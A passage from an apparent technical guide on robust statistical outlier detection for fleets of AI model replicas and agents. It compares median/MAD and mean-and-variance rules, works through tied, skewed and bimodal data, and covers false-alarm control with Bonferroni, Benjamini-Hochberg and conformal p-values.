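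An estimate based on sorted values can have a breakdown point below one half. The interquartile range, the distance between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, has a breakdown point of only 25%, because faulty instances that fill the top quarter of the fleet control the upper quantile. Rousseeuw and Hubert give 50% for the MAD and also for Qₙ, an estimate of spread based on the distances between all pairs of observations.

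### When the estimate breaks but the rule still works

A low breakdown point doesn't always make a detection rule useless. In a fleet of 100, one replica that refuses everything can ruin the mean and the standard deviation, but its z-score can still reach 9.9, so the rule flags it. A rule's *masking breakdown point*, the share of faulty instances at which even an extreme fault can go unflagged, matters more to an operator. For the mean-and-variance rule with a cut-off of 3, it is about 10% in a large fleet. For a rule built on the median and the MAD, it is about one half. Below that share, the limit stays within a fixed distance of the healthy values, so a large enough fault always exceeds it.

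Davies and Gather, who assess rules this way, also give an outlier rule based on a suggestion by the statistician Frank Hampel. Engineers often call the median-and-MAD rule the Hampel identifier.

### How far one bad value moves each estimate

The breakdown point describes the worst that a large share of bad data can do. For a small share, statisticians use the *influence function*, which Hampel treats as essentially the first derivative of an estimate in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). Its value at x is the distance the estimate moves when a tiny share of instances that all have the value x is added, divided by that share.

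For a normal fleet, with everything in healthy standard deviations and x measured from the centre, the standard formulas give these values:

| Estimate | Influence at x | x = 3 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | x | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | (x² − 1)/2 | 4 | 49.5 | 4,999.5 |
| Median | 1.25 for any x above the centre | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Scaled MAD | 1.17 beyond 0.6745 on either side, −1.17 inside | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

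The shift in the mean or median is approximately its influence multiplied by the share of bad instances. If 1% of the fleet is at 10 standard deviations, the mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations and the median by 0.0125. If that 1% is at 100 standard deviations instead, the mean moves by 1 standard deviation, while the median still moves by 0.0125.

Adding 1% of instances at the top of the ranking moves the median up by about half a percentage point in the ranking. In a normal distribution, instances are densest near the centre, so this moves the median's value by only 0.0125 standard deviations. The shift is the same however far out the new instances lie.

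The negative influence in the last row means that faulty instances with ordinary readings make the MAD smaller. Suppose that 20% of a fleet is stuck reporting exactly the healthy average, perhaps because of a cached reading. The scaled MAD falls to 0.72 of its proper value, so a nominal cut-off of 3.5 acts like one of 2.5 healthy standard deviations. The result is swamping, as the share of healthy instances that the rule flags rises from about 0.05% to 1.1%.

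### A minority still distorts the baseline

The median and the MAD do not break down when less than half the data is bad, but they do shift. In the running example, the ten healthy replicas alone have a median of 2.0% and a MAD of 0.10 points, so the faulty replicas raised the MAD by half. Measured against the healthy replicas alone, the faulty ones would have scored 27 instead of 17.8. This fault was large enough to be detected anyway, but a smaller one could be missed.

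For a large fleet we can calculate the loss. Let the healthy instances be a share 1 − ε of the fleet and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the faulty ones all lie far above them. Half of the fleet is below the median m, and that half is entirely healthy, so

(1 − ε) · Φ(m) = 1/2

where Φ(m) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below m. With 20% contamination, Φ(m) must be 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and m is 0.32. With 40%, Φ(m) must be 0.833, and m is 0.97.

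The MAD, d, follows in the same way. Half of the fleet lies within d of the median, and those instances are all healthy too:

(1 − ε) · [Φ(m + d) − Φ(m − d)] = 1/2

With 20% contamination the bracket must equal 0.625, which gives d = 0.933. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives a scaled MAD of 1.38, so the rule overestimates the healthy spread by 38%. With 40%, d is 1.94 and the scaled MAD is 2.88, nearly three times the healthy spread. A faulty instance must lie above m plus 3.5 times the scaled MAD, which is

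0.32 + 3.5 × 1.38 = 5.2 at 20%, and 0.97 + 3.5 × 2.88 = 11.0 at 40%

The next table covers more contamination levels, with the earlier results for the mean-and-variance rule in the last column. All distances are in standard deviations of the healthy instances.

| Contamination | Shift of the median | Scaled MAD | Smallest fault above a robust cut-off of 3.5 | Smallest fault above a mean-and-variance cut-off of 3 |
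| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 1.06 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.14 | 4.1 | none |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.38 | 5.2 | none |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.84 | 7.0 | none |
| 40% | 0.97 | 2.88 | 11.0 | none |
| 45% | 1.34 | 3.96 | 15.2 | none |

Most of the loss comes from the inflated spread. At 40% contamination, the shifted centre accounts for only about one of the 11 standard deviations. The influence function understates both effects because it describes very small shares of contamination, and the effects grow faster than the share. It predicts a median shift of 0.25 at 20% contamination and 0.50 at 40%.

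Faults are harder to detect when they all lie on the same side of the healthy instances. If half of the faulty instances lie far above the healthy ones and half far below, the median does not move and only the median absolute deviation grows. The smallest fault that exceeds the cut-off is then 4.6 standard deviations at 20% contamination and 7.2 at 40%.

In either case, healthy instances cause fewer false alarms, because the inflated spread moves the limits away from them. At 20% contamination on the high side, the rule flags a healthy instance for a low value only if it lies about 4.5 standard deviations below the healthy mean. If the rule flags many faulty instances and hardly any healthy ones, it may therefore be missing the milder faults.

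### Published comparisons

Reimann, Filzmoser and Garrett (2005), in *Background and threshold*, compared the two kinds of rule by simulation. They work in geochemistry, where the task is to find soil samples whose metal content comes from an ore deposit or from pollution. They generated samples of 500 values, of which 0% to 40% were outliers, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The healthy values came from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outliers came from a second distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of 10 in one experiment and 5 in another. Both rules used a cut-off of 2, which flags about 4.6% of clean normal data in large samples.

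With outliers at 10, the mean-and-variance rule flagged about the right number of values up to 10% contamination and far too few above that. The median rule flagged slightly too many values up to almost 20% and the right number from there to 40%. With outliers at 5, the mean-and-variance rule was reliable only at around 5% contamination. The median rule flagged too many values at low contamination, came close to the right number at 15% and failed at 25%.

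These counts include both correct and false flags. The formulas above, and the corresponding ones for the mean and standard deviation, separate the two and imply the following recall for each rule in the same set-up.

| Contamination | Outliers at 10, mean rule | Outliers at 10, median rule | Outliers at 5, mean rule | Outliers at 5, median rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
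| 10% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 99% |
| 20% | 40% | 100% | 32% | 97% |
| 30% | 1% | 100% | 7% | 78% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 1% | 5% |

At 40% contamination the median rule misses about 95% of outliers that lie five standard deviations out, although neither the median nor the MAD has broken down. Reimann and colleagues conclude that above 15% contamination only the median rule performs adequately, and that it does so until the outliers start to dominate the data at 50%. Their experiment with outliers ten standard deviations out supports this up to 40% contamination, the highest level tested, but their experiment with outliers five standard deviations out doesn't. By the same formulas, the median rule would start to miss even outliers ten standard deviations out before contamination reached 50%, and would flag only about 77% of them at 45%.

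They also tested Tukey's boxplot rule, which flags values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data. It did best when contamination was low. With outliers at 10, it worked up to 25% contamination, the breakdown point of the interquartile range, but with outliers at 5 it worked only up to 15%.

Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013) reported that researchers still commonly identified outliers as values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and proposed using the median absolute deviation instead.

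Hochenbaum and colleagues switched to the median and the MAD in software that checked Twitter's production metrics every day. The software compared one metric's values at different times, after removing its regular daily pattern, instead of comparing machines with one another. The first version used the extreme Studentized deviate test from the previous section, but some metrics contained so many anomalies that the test's means and standard deviations became unreliable. The second version, which uses the median and the MAD, tolerates more anomalies but takes more computation.

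Such metrics were the exception at Twitter, where anomalies typically made up less than 1% of the data in application metrics, such as tweets per second, and less than 5% in system metrics, such as processor load. At 5% contamination, the smallest fault the median rule flags is 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 4.4 for the mean-and-variance rule, so the choice of rule would have made little difference on most of Twitter's metrics. In a small fleet, a single fault can exceed that level of contamination, since one faulty replica in twelve is 8%.

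## What robust rules cost on clean, tied and skewed data

On a clean fleet with normally distributed readings, the mean and the standard deviation are the most precise estimates an operator can use, and the median and the MAD are less precise. Statisticians measure the loss by *efficiency*, the variance of the classical estimate divided by the variance of its replacement on the same data. In a large fleet of this kind, the median has an efficiency of 64% and the MAD about 37%. A MAD computed from 100 instances therefore estimates the healthy spread about as precisely as a standard deviation computed from 37.

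These percentages hold only for normal data. *Smoothed Quantile Estimation via Interpolation to the Mean* (2025) points out that quantile-based estimates can be more efficient than the mean when the distribution is asymmetric or heavy-tailed.

### Noise and false alarms in small clean fleets

Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, simulated ten million clean normal samples of each size from 2 to 100. The first two columns below give the efficiencies they reported. The next two are calculated from the variances they reported and show how far each estimate of spread typically is from the true value, after correction for its average error.

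| Fleet size | Efficiency of median | Efficiency of MAD | Typical error of standard deviation | Typical error of scaled MAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 72% | 47% | 24% | 37% |
| 12 | 71% | 45% | 22% | 34% |
| 20 | 68% | 41% | 16% | 26% |
| 30 | 67% | 40% | 13% | 21% |

The MAD of thirty replicas is about as noisy as the standard deviation of twelve. The published efficiencies compare uncorrected estimates. Correcting both the MAD and the standard deviation lowers the MAD's efficiency to 42% for ten instances and 38% for thirty. This agrees with *Quantile absolute deviation* (Akinshin, 2022), which reports an efficiency below 40% for samples larger than 14.

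Most of a detection rule's loss of accuracy comes from the MAD. In a fleet of twenty, the median typically misses the true centre by 0.27 standard deviations of the healthy instances and the mean by 0.22, a negligible difference. But a 26% error in the estimated spread moves a cut-off of 3.5 by 0.9 standard deviations. When the MAD is too small, the rule flags healthy instances. Days when the MAD is too large and the rule flags no healthy instances don't cancel those false alarms.

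The next table shows the share of clean fleets in which each rule flags at least one instance. The median rule's figures come from interpolating Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulated cut-offs, and the mean-and-variance rule's figures follow from the t-distribution. Each figure applies to one statistic in one window; a later section adds up the false alarms of a whole fleet.

| Fleet size | Mean-and-variance rule, cut-off 3 | Median rule, cut-off 3.5 |
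| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0% | 9% |
| 20 | 1% | 7% |
| 30 | 3% | 6–7% |
| 40 | 6% | 6% |

The first row shows a zero only because a three-standard-deviation rule can't flag anything in a fleet of ten. A fairer comparison sets both rules to raise a false flag in 5% of clean fleets. For ten instances, the cut-offs are then 2.29 for the mean-and-variance rule and 4.19 for the median rule. To be flagged, a single faulty instance must lie, on average, about 3.9 healthy standard deviations above the healthy mean under the mean-and-variance rule and about 4.4 under the median rule. For twenty instances, the figures are about 3.6 and 3.9. So when exactly one instance is faulty, it must lie between a third and half of a standard deviation further out for the median rule to flag it. With two equal faults among ten instances, the mean-and-variance rule can't flag either one, because their scores can't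 exceed 1.90, which is below the cut-off.

### Correcting the MAD for fleet size

The factor 1.4826 is right only for large fleets. In small ones the scaled MAD is too low on average, by 8.7% for ten instances, 4.1% for twenty and 2.7% for thirty in Park and colleagues' simulations. Akinshin (2022), in *Finite-sample bias-correction factors for the median absolute deviation*, lists the factors that remove this bias:

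| Fleet size | 5 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor replacing 1.4826 | 1.8039 | 1.6247 | 1.5962 | 1.5457 | 1.5230 | 1.5063 | 1.4942 |

For more than nine instances, Croux and Rousseeuw's older formula, 1.4826 × n/(n − 0.8), comes within 1% of these values.

The correction removes only a small part of the false alarms. In clean fleets of ten with a cut-off of 3.5, it lowers the share with a false flag from about 9% to about 7%. The remaining false alarms come from noise in the MAD, which no constant can remove. In the running example, the correction lowers the scores of replicas 11 and 12 from 17.8 to 16.5. Iglewicz and Hoaglin simulated their cut-offs without the correction, so an operator who uses those cut-offs should leave it out.

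### When most instances report the same value

Suppose twelve agents make the same number of tool calls in a day. Eight have no errors, two have one, one has two and the last has fourteen. The median is 0, and so is the MAD, because more than half of the distances from the median are 0. Dividing by the MAD then gives every agent with an error an infinite score, so the rule flags four of the twelve agents and scores those with one error the same as the one with fourteen.

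The mean-and-variance rule does better here. The mean is 1.5 errors and the standard deviation is 3.99, so the agent with fourteen errors scores 3.13 and the rule flags only that agent.

Akinshin calls the share of identical values at which an estimate of spread becomes zero its *degenerate point*. It is 50% for the MAD and the interquartile range, 80% for the interdecile range (the distance between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles) and 100% for the standard deviation. If error counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, more than half of them are zero when the average is below 0.693.

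The simplest repair is to use the MAD or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum scaled MAD of one error, the agents score 0, 1, 2 and 14, and only the last exceeds the cutoff of 3.5. With a minimum of 0.2, an agent with a single error scores 5 and is flagged. When the minimum applies, the rule becomes a fixed limit of 3.5 times that minimum above the median, so the operator has to know in advance how much variation is harmless.

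Another repair is to use a wider quantile range. In this example, the interdecile range is 1.9 errors, and dividing it by 2.56 to make it comparable to a standard deviation gives 0.74. The agent with fourteen errors then scores 18.9, and no other agent scores above 3.5. But if the agent with two errors also had fourteen, the range would grow to 12.7 and both agents would score only 2.8. Akinshin's *quantile absolute deviation* makes this trade-off explicit by replacing the median distance from the median with the p-quantile of those distances. Its degenerate point is p and its breakdown point is 1 − p, so raising p to tolerate more ties reduces the tolerance of faults by the same amount.

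A model for counts avoids dividing by an estimated spread. In a Poisson distribution with average λ, the share of zeros is e^(−λ), so eight zeros among twelve agents give λ = −ln(8/12) = 0.41. The agent with fourteen errors barely distorts this estimate, because it counts only as one nonzero agent. Under the model, a healthy agent has a 6% chance of two or more errors, which is unremarkable among twelve agents, and a chance below one in 10¹⁶ of fourteen or more. The model can also handle unequal workloads by making each agent's expected count proportional to its number of calls.

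Real tool errors are often burstier than a Poisson model predicts, since an agent may retry a failing call many times. The model would then flag healthy agents. A negative binomial distribution has an extra parameter for this variation, but the operator must estimate it, and faulty agents can inflate the estimate.

A longer window helps where delay is acceptable. At 0.41 errors a day, an agent averages 2.8 a week, and only about 6% of healthy agents would have none. But the median and the MAD would still move in whole steps. *Robust statistics for rejection-sampling timings* (Bernstein, 2025) gives a simple example of the resulting instability: the number of coin flips needed to get a first head. Half of the values are 1, so the median of a large sample is 1 in almost half of all samples and 2 in almost half. A tiny amount of contamination can push it to either value. The previous section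 showed that one bad value has a small, bounded influence in a normal fleet, but this doesn't carry over to such data.

### When the healthy values are skewed

Latencies and token counts usually have a long upper tail. A replica's average over thousands of answers is much less skewed than the individual answers, so the problem is worst when each instance is a single agent run. Take twelve healthy runs that used, in thousands of tokens,

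8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 26, 32, 42, 60, 95

The median is 20 and the MAD is 9. A cut-off of 3.5 puts the upper limit at 67, so the rule flags the healthy run at 95. The lower limit is below zero, so the rule cannot flag a run for stopping too soon. NIST's *sn scale* notes that the MAD implicitly assumes symmetry, because it measures distances from a central value without regard to direction.

When the data have a heavier tail, the rule flags a large part of the fleet. Akinshin examines a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, in which 17.6% of values lie more than three scaled MADs from the median, compared with 0.3% in a normal distribution.

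Several remedies stretch the upper limit. For the twelve runs they give these results:

| Rule | Lower limit | Upper limit | Healthy runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median and MAD, cut-off 3.5 | none | 67 | 95 |
| Median and MAD of the logarithms, cut-off 3.5 | 1.6 | 254 | none |
| Separate spreads above and below the median, cut-off 3.5 | none | 108 | none |
| Ordinary box plot | none | 73 | 95 |
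| Adjusted box plot | 7.8 | 190 | none |
| Mean and standard deviation, cut-off 3 | none | 106 | none |

Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal distances, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. A MAD rule applied to the logarithms keeps its breakdown point of one half and can flag a run that stopped after 1,000 tokens. But a run stuck in a loop could use 250,000 tokens before the rule flagged it. Zeros have no logarithm, and if a small constant is added to every value to get around this, the scores depend on the constant. The transform also does not always remove the skew. In the Pareto example, the logarithms still have a long upper tail, and nearly 6% of them lie more than three scaled MADs from their median.

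To get separate spreads, the operator takes the median distance from the fleet median for the runs above it (here 17) and for the runs below it (here 7). Each spread uses only half of the fleet, so it is noisier than the ordinary MAD.

Hubert and Vandervieren (2008), in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions*, propose a correction to Tukey's box plot rule, which often wrongly flags many points in skewed data. Their version measures skewness with the *medcouple*, M. For each pair of values on opposite sides of the median, the calculation subtracts the lower value's distance to the median from the upper value's distance and divides by the gap between the two values. M is the median of these ratios. It is 0 for symmetric data and can't exceed 1. With the default constants in R Documentation's *Statistics for Skewness-adjusted Boxplots*, the limits for right-skewed data are

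Q₁ − 1.5 · e^(−4M) · IQR and Q₃ + 1.5 · e^(3M) · IQR

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the quartiles and IQR is the interquartile range. For the twelve runs, the quartiles are 13 and 37 and M is 0.48. The lower limit of 7.8 falls just below the healthy run at 8, which is uncomfortably close, and with so few runs M itself is uncertain.

Box plots and separate spreads also tolerate fewer faults, because a high-side fault in a quarter of the fleet looks like a long upper tail. In the running example, all of these rules flag replicas 11 and 12 when those two are faulty. If replica 10 also refuses 6.0% of requests, they miss all three, while the symmetric median rule still gives each a score of 17.8. An operator who knows from clean data that a statistic is skewed can choose the transform in advance instead of estimating the skew from a fleet that may contain faulty replicas.

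### When the fleet has two healthy groups

Suppose twelve replicas run on two kinds of chip. Eight have the slower chip and produce 49, 49, 50, 50, 50, 51, 51 and 52 tokens per second, and four have the faster one and produce 79, 80, 80 and 81. The median is 51 and the scaled MAD is 2.2, so every replica with the faster chip scores above 12, and the median-based rule flags all four even though they are healthy. The mean-and-variance rule flags none, because the gap between the groups inflates the standard deviation.

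Now suppose six replicas use each type of chip, with rates of 49 to 52 on one and 79 to 82 on the other. The median falls halfway between the groups, at 65.5, and the scaled MAD is 22. Both rules would miss a replica that stopped completely, which would score only −2.9 on the median-based rule and −2.5 on the mean-and-variance rule. A change in the mix of chips can therefore turn swamping into masking even if no replica changes.

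The estimates can be unstable even when the mix is constant. Akinshin drew 1,000 samples of 100 values from a distribution with a quarter of its values between 0 and 1, half between 4 and 5, and a quarter between 8 and 9. The MADs of these samples fell into three separate clusters.

Bernstein found the same kind of instability in real timings of cryptographic software. Some of these programs repeat a step until it succeeds, so their timings jump between distinct levels. In one case the jump lies at the 49.4th percentile, and even 10,000 measurements could give a median of either 270 million or 320 million processor cycles. He proposes averaging the middle quarter of the sorted values instead of taking the median. On one computer, this average differed from the median by more than 1% in only 5,902 of about 2.5 million sets of timings, but the largest differences reached 40%.

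Averaging makes the centre more stable, but with two equal groups it still falls between them, where there are no replicas. If the operator knows which chip each replica has, it is better to subtract each group's median from its members' values and compute one MAD from all twelve differences. In the evenly split fleet, the stopped replica would then score −68, while the healthy ones would stay within about 2 of zero. However, each median is then computed from only six replicas, so three faulty ones in a group can ruin it.

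Without labels, an operator could use software to look for clusters, but instances that share a fault also form a cluster. The twelve refusal rates can't show whether replicas 11 and 12, both at 6.0%, are faulty or are a small healthy group on different hardware.

### Other robust estimates

Several estimates lose less precision than the median and the MAD. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of values at each end and averages the rest. A *winsorised mean* instead replaces those values with the nearest remaining value before averaging. *Huber's M-estimator* gives full weight to instances near the centre and progressively less to those farther out. The *Hodges–Lehmann estimate* is the median of the averages of all pairs of values.

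The *Shamos estimate* measures spread as the median distance between all pairs of instances. *Qₙ* uses roughly the first quartile of those distances. *Sₙ* takes each instance's median distance to the others, then the median of those medians.

The figures below apply to large samples from a normal distribution. Those for the trimmed, winsorised and Huber estimates follow from standard formulas. The rest come from CRAN's *Introduction to robscale*, Akinshin, and Park and colleagues.

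| Estimate | Breakdown point | Efficiency | When it is the better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Centre** | | | |
| Mean | 0% | 100% | Clean data, or a trusted baseline |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 10% | 94% | Few faults, and ties that make the median jump |
| Winsorised mean, 10% at each end | 10% | 97% | As above, when precision matters more |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 29% | 95% | A precise centre with up to a quarter of the fleet faulty |
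| Huber's M-estimator | 50% | 95% | A precise centre with an unknown share of faults |
| Median | 50% | 64% | Heavy contamination, or a need for simplicity |
| **Spread** | | | |
| Standard deviation | 0% | 100% | Clean data, or many tied values |
| Winsorised standard deviation, 10% at each end | 10% | 71% | Few faults and many tied values |
| Interquartile range | 25% | 37% | Skewed data, with limits set from each quartile |
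| Shamos | 29% | 86% | Small fleets with few faults |
| Quantile absolute deviation, p = 0.68 | 32% | 54% | Ties in slightly more than half of the fleet |
| Sₙ | 50% | 58% | Asymmetric data with an unknown share of faults |
| Qₙ | 50% | 82% | Mild contamination in a large fleet |
| MAD | 50% | 37% | Heavy contamination |

The breakdown point shown for Huber's estimator assumes that the MAD sets its scale, so the estimator also fails when the MAD is zero. Sₙ and Qₙ are also zero in the tool-error example. A better estimate of the centre improves detection only a little, because most of the noise in the limits comes from estimating the spread.

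Qₙ has the same breakdown point as the MAD and more than twice its efficiency, but faulty instances inflate it more. If 20% of a large fleet lies far above the healthy instances and the faulty ones also lie far from each other, the MAD overestimates the healthy spread by 38% and Qₙ by 60%. If only 5% are faulty, the errors fall to 6% and 11%, and in a fleet of moderate size the lower noise of Qₙ matters more than this difference. Its efficiency advantage shrinks in small fleets. Akinshin (2022), in *Finite-sample Rousseeuw-Croux scale estimators*, reports that Sₙ and Qₙ are noticeably less efficient in small samples than their large-sample figures suggest.

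Park and colleagues compared three bias-corrected estimates of spread in a simulated factory control chart with ten groups of five measurements. They recorded the mean squared error of three times the estimated standard deviation. On clean data, this error was 0.12 for the standard deviation, 0.16 for the Shamos estimate and 0.31 for the MAD. After they shifted one of the fifty measurements by ten standard deviations, the errors rose to 1.46, 0.25 and 0.37 respectively. The Shamos estimate was thus only slightly less accurate than the standard deviation on clean data and the most accurate of the three on contaminated data, but 2% contamination is a mild test. In a fleet of twelve, the Shamos estimate withstands three faulty instances and the MAD five.

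A high breakdown point is a disadvantage when the operator is checking whether one instance's readings have started to vary more. *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* (2016) calls that kind of robustness counterproductive for finding such changes. If almost half of the readings can have little effect on an estimate, a change that has affected only the most recent third may also have little effect on it.

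## Setting the alarm threshold for a whole fleet

An operator who watches 1,000 instances and computes 20 statistics for each runs 20,000 tests in every window. If healthy values are normally distributed, 0.27% of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Even with a perfect baseline and no faults, a three-deviation rule would raise about 54 false alarms per window, or about 1,300 a day with hourly windows. Raising the cut-off to 3.5 deviations would still give about nine per window.

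These alarms are spread across many instances. Each healthy instance is checked on 20 statistics, so if the statistics are independent, about 53 of the 1,000 instances will have at least one alarm in a given window.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. For K independent tests that each have a false-alarm probability of α, it is

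1 − (1 − α)^K

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives this formula as the reason not to test each monitored feature separately. With a three-deviation rule, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% for 20 tests, 24% for 100 and 93% for 1,000.

The *Bonferroni correction* limits the family-wise error rate by running each test at α/K. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% in 20,000 tests, each test's false-alarm probability is limited to 0.0000025, which raises the cut-off from 3 to 4.71 standard deviations. This reduces the chance of catching a fault that shifts a statistic by four healthy standard deviations from 84% to 24%.

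The higher cut-off also depends heavily on the far tail of the normal distribution, where an operator has almost no data. A t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution but has slightly heavier tails. If the healthy values follow that distribution, a cut-off of 4.71 standard deviations gives about seven false alarms per window instead of the intended 0.05.

An operator who is willing to check a few healthy instances may prefer to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) illustrates the difference with 20 detections, one of which is false. The share of false detections is 5%, although a false detection has certainly occurred.

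The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It takes a *p-value* for each test, which is the probability that a healthy instance would give a result at least as extreme. The operator sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with kα/K. The procedure finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and flags the k smallest p-values. Here it is for ten instances with α at 10%:

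| k | p-value | Limit | Within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.02 | no |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.240 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.410 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.580 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.770 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.10 | no |

The largest k that passes is 4, so the procedure flags the first four instances, including the second, which exceeded its own limit. The Bonferroni correction would use a limit of 0.01 for all ten instances and flag only the first. With no correction, a limit of 0.1 would flag five.

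If the operator flags every instance with a p-value of at most t, the expected number of false flags is at most Kt. Setting t to the limit kα/K makes this bound kα, which is a share α of the k flags.

In the large fleet, this procedure is no better than Bonferroni at finding a single fault, because the fault's p-value must still be below α/K. If the procedure flags 100 of the 20,000 tests, however, the p-value limit rises to 0.0005, which corresponds to about 3.5 standard deviations. The procedure therefore finds milder faults when there are many of them.

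When nothing is wrong, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the probability of raising at least one flag. With α at 10% and hourly windows, the operator of a healthy fleet should expect false alarms in up to 2.4 windows a day. The rate is an average, and the share of false flags in a particular window can be much higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share that hold for all cut-offs at once, so an operator can choose the cut-off after seeing the data.

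The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and, as Benjamini and Yekutieli proved, for tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. Twenty statistics from one instance may satisfy neither condition. Their modified version works under any dependence, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, where K is the number of tests. This sum is about 10.5 for 20,000 tests.

It is often easier to combine the 20 statistics into one score per instance, such as the largest of its robust z-scores. That leaves 1,000 tests, and each flag refers to an instance, which is what an engineer has to investigate. But nobody knows the distribution of such a score in advance, so the operator needs another way to get a p-value.

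### Ranking an instance among reference scores

A *conformal p-value* comes from ranking. The operator collects anomaly scores from n instances known to be healthy, computes the same score for the new instance and counts the reference scores that are at least as high. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If three of 99 reference scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100, or 0.04. If none are, p is 0.01.

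A healthy new instance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 4% chance of being among the top four. In general, the probability that a healthy instance gets a p-value of α or less is at most α. This holds for any distribution, so skewed token counts need no transformation. It also holds for any scoring method, although a bad one will find few faults.

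The argument assumes that the healthy instance and the reference instances are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change the probabilities. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that the method needs only exchangeability, which independent draws from one distribution satisfy. A new model version, different traffic or a different kind of chip can break exchangeability.

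The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), however bad the fault. If the operator ranks each of the twelve replicas against the other eleven, no p-value can be below 1/12, or 0.083. Replicas 11 and 12, tied at 6.0%, each get 2/12, or 0.17.

A bigger fleet doesn't solve this, because ranking K instances against each other always gives the p-values 1/K, 2/K, …, 1 when there are no ties. The k-th of these is k/K, which is always above its Benjamini-Hochberg limit of kα/K, so the procedure never flags anything. Some instance ranks first in every window, whether or not it is faulty, so the reference scores have to come from elsewhere, such as earlier windows.

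If k faults all score above every reference instance, the procedure flags them only when 1/(n + 1) is at most kα/K. With α at 10%, the operator then needs at least this many reference scores:

| Tests per window | One clear fault | Two | Ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 119 | 59 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 9,999 | 4,999 | 999 |
| 20,000 | 199,999 | 99,999 | 19,999 |

Ten earlier days would supply 120 scores for the twelve replicas. Using each day's robust z-scores rather than raw refusal rates would let the reference adjust to changes in the workload. But the scores would not all be independent, because they come from the same twelve replicas, and faults may have gone unnoticed on some of those days.

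Even with a clean and independent reference set, the guarantee holds only on average over possible reference sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that an operator usually has one set and keeps using it. If that set contains unusually few high scores, the threshold stays too low for as long as the set is in use. With 100 reference scores and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, about one set in twenty gives an actual rate above 15%. With 1,600 scores and a target of 1%, about 3% of sets give a rate above 1.5%. For n reference scores and a target rate α, the relative spread of the actual rate is roughly 1/√(nα), so low targets need large sets.

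Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of reference sets. With 1,000 reference scores, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, which reduces recall somewhat.

When instances are tested against the same reference set, their p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same random sample of reference scores. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is of a positive kind under which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid. However, it invalidates Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether the fleet contains any fault. When there are three times as many tested instances as reference scores and both numbers are large, Fisher's test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

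### When the reference set contains faults

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study what happens when some of the supposedly healthy reference instances are faulty. Suppose the reference set has n₀ healthy instances and n₁ faulty ones. Let Q be the cut-off, the reference score that a new instance must exceed to get a p-value of α or less, and let F₁(Q) be the share of faulty reference instances that score at or below it. For a healthy new instance, their lemma states that

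P(p ≤ α) ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − E[F₁(Q)])

where E denotes the average over possible reference sets. If the reference set were clean, a share of about 1 − α would lie at or below the cut-off. When a smaller share of the faulty instances does, the bracket is positive and the true false-alarm rate is below the target.

If an operator has 2,500 reference scores, 25 of them from faulty instances, and sets a target of 2%, the cut-off leaves 50 scores above it. If those 50 include all 25 faulty instances, they include only 25 of the 2,475 healthy ones, so a healthy new instance has about a 1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, half of what the operator intended.

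A cautious threshold lowers recall. Suppose 75 of the 2,500 reference instances have the same fault and all score above every healthy one, so they fill all 50 places above the cut-off. A new instance with that fault is flagged only if it ranks in the top 50 of the 76 faulty instances, which happens 66% of the time. With a target of 1%, this falls to 33%. With a clean reference set, the rule would catch the fault every time, so this is masking again, even though the rule uses no mean or standard deviation.

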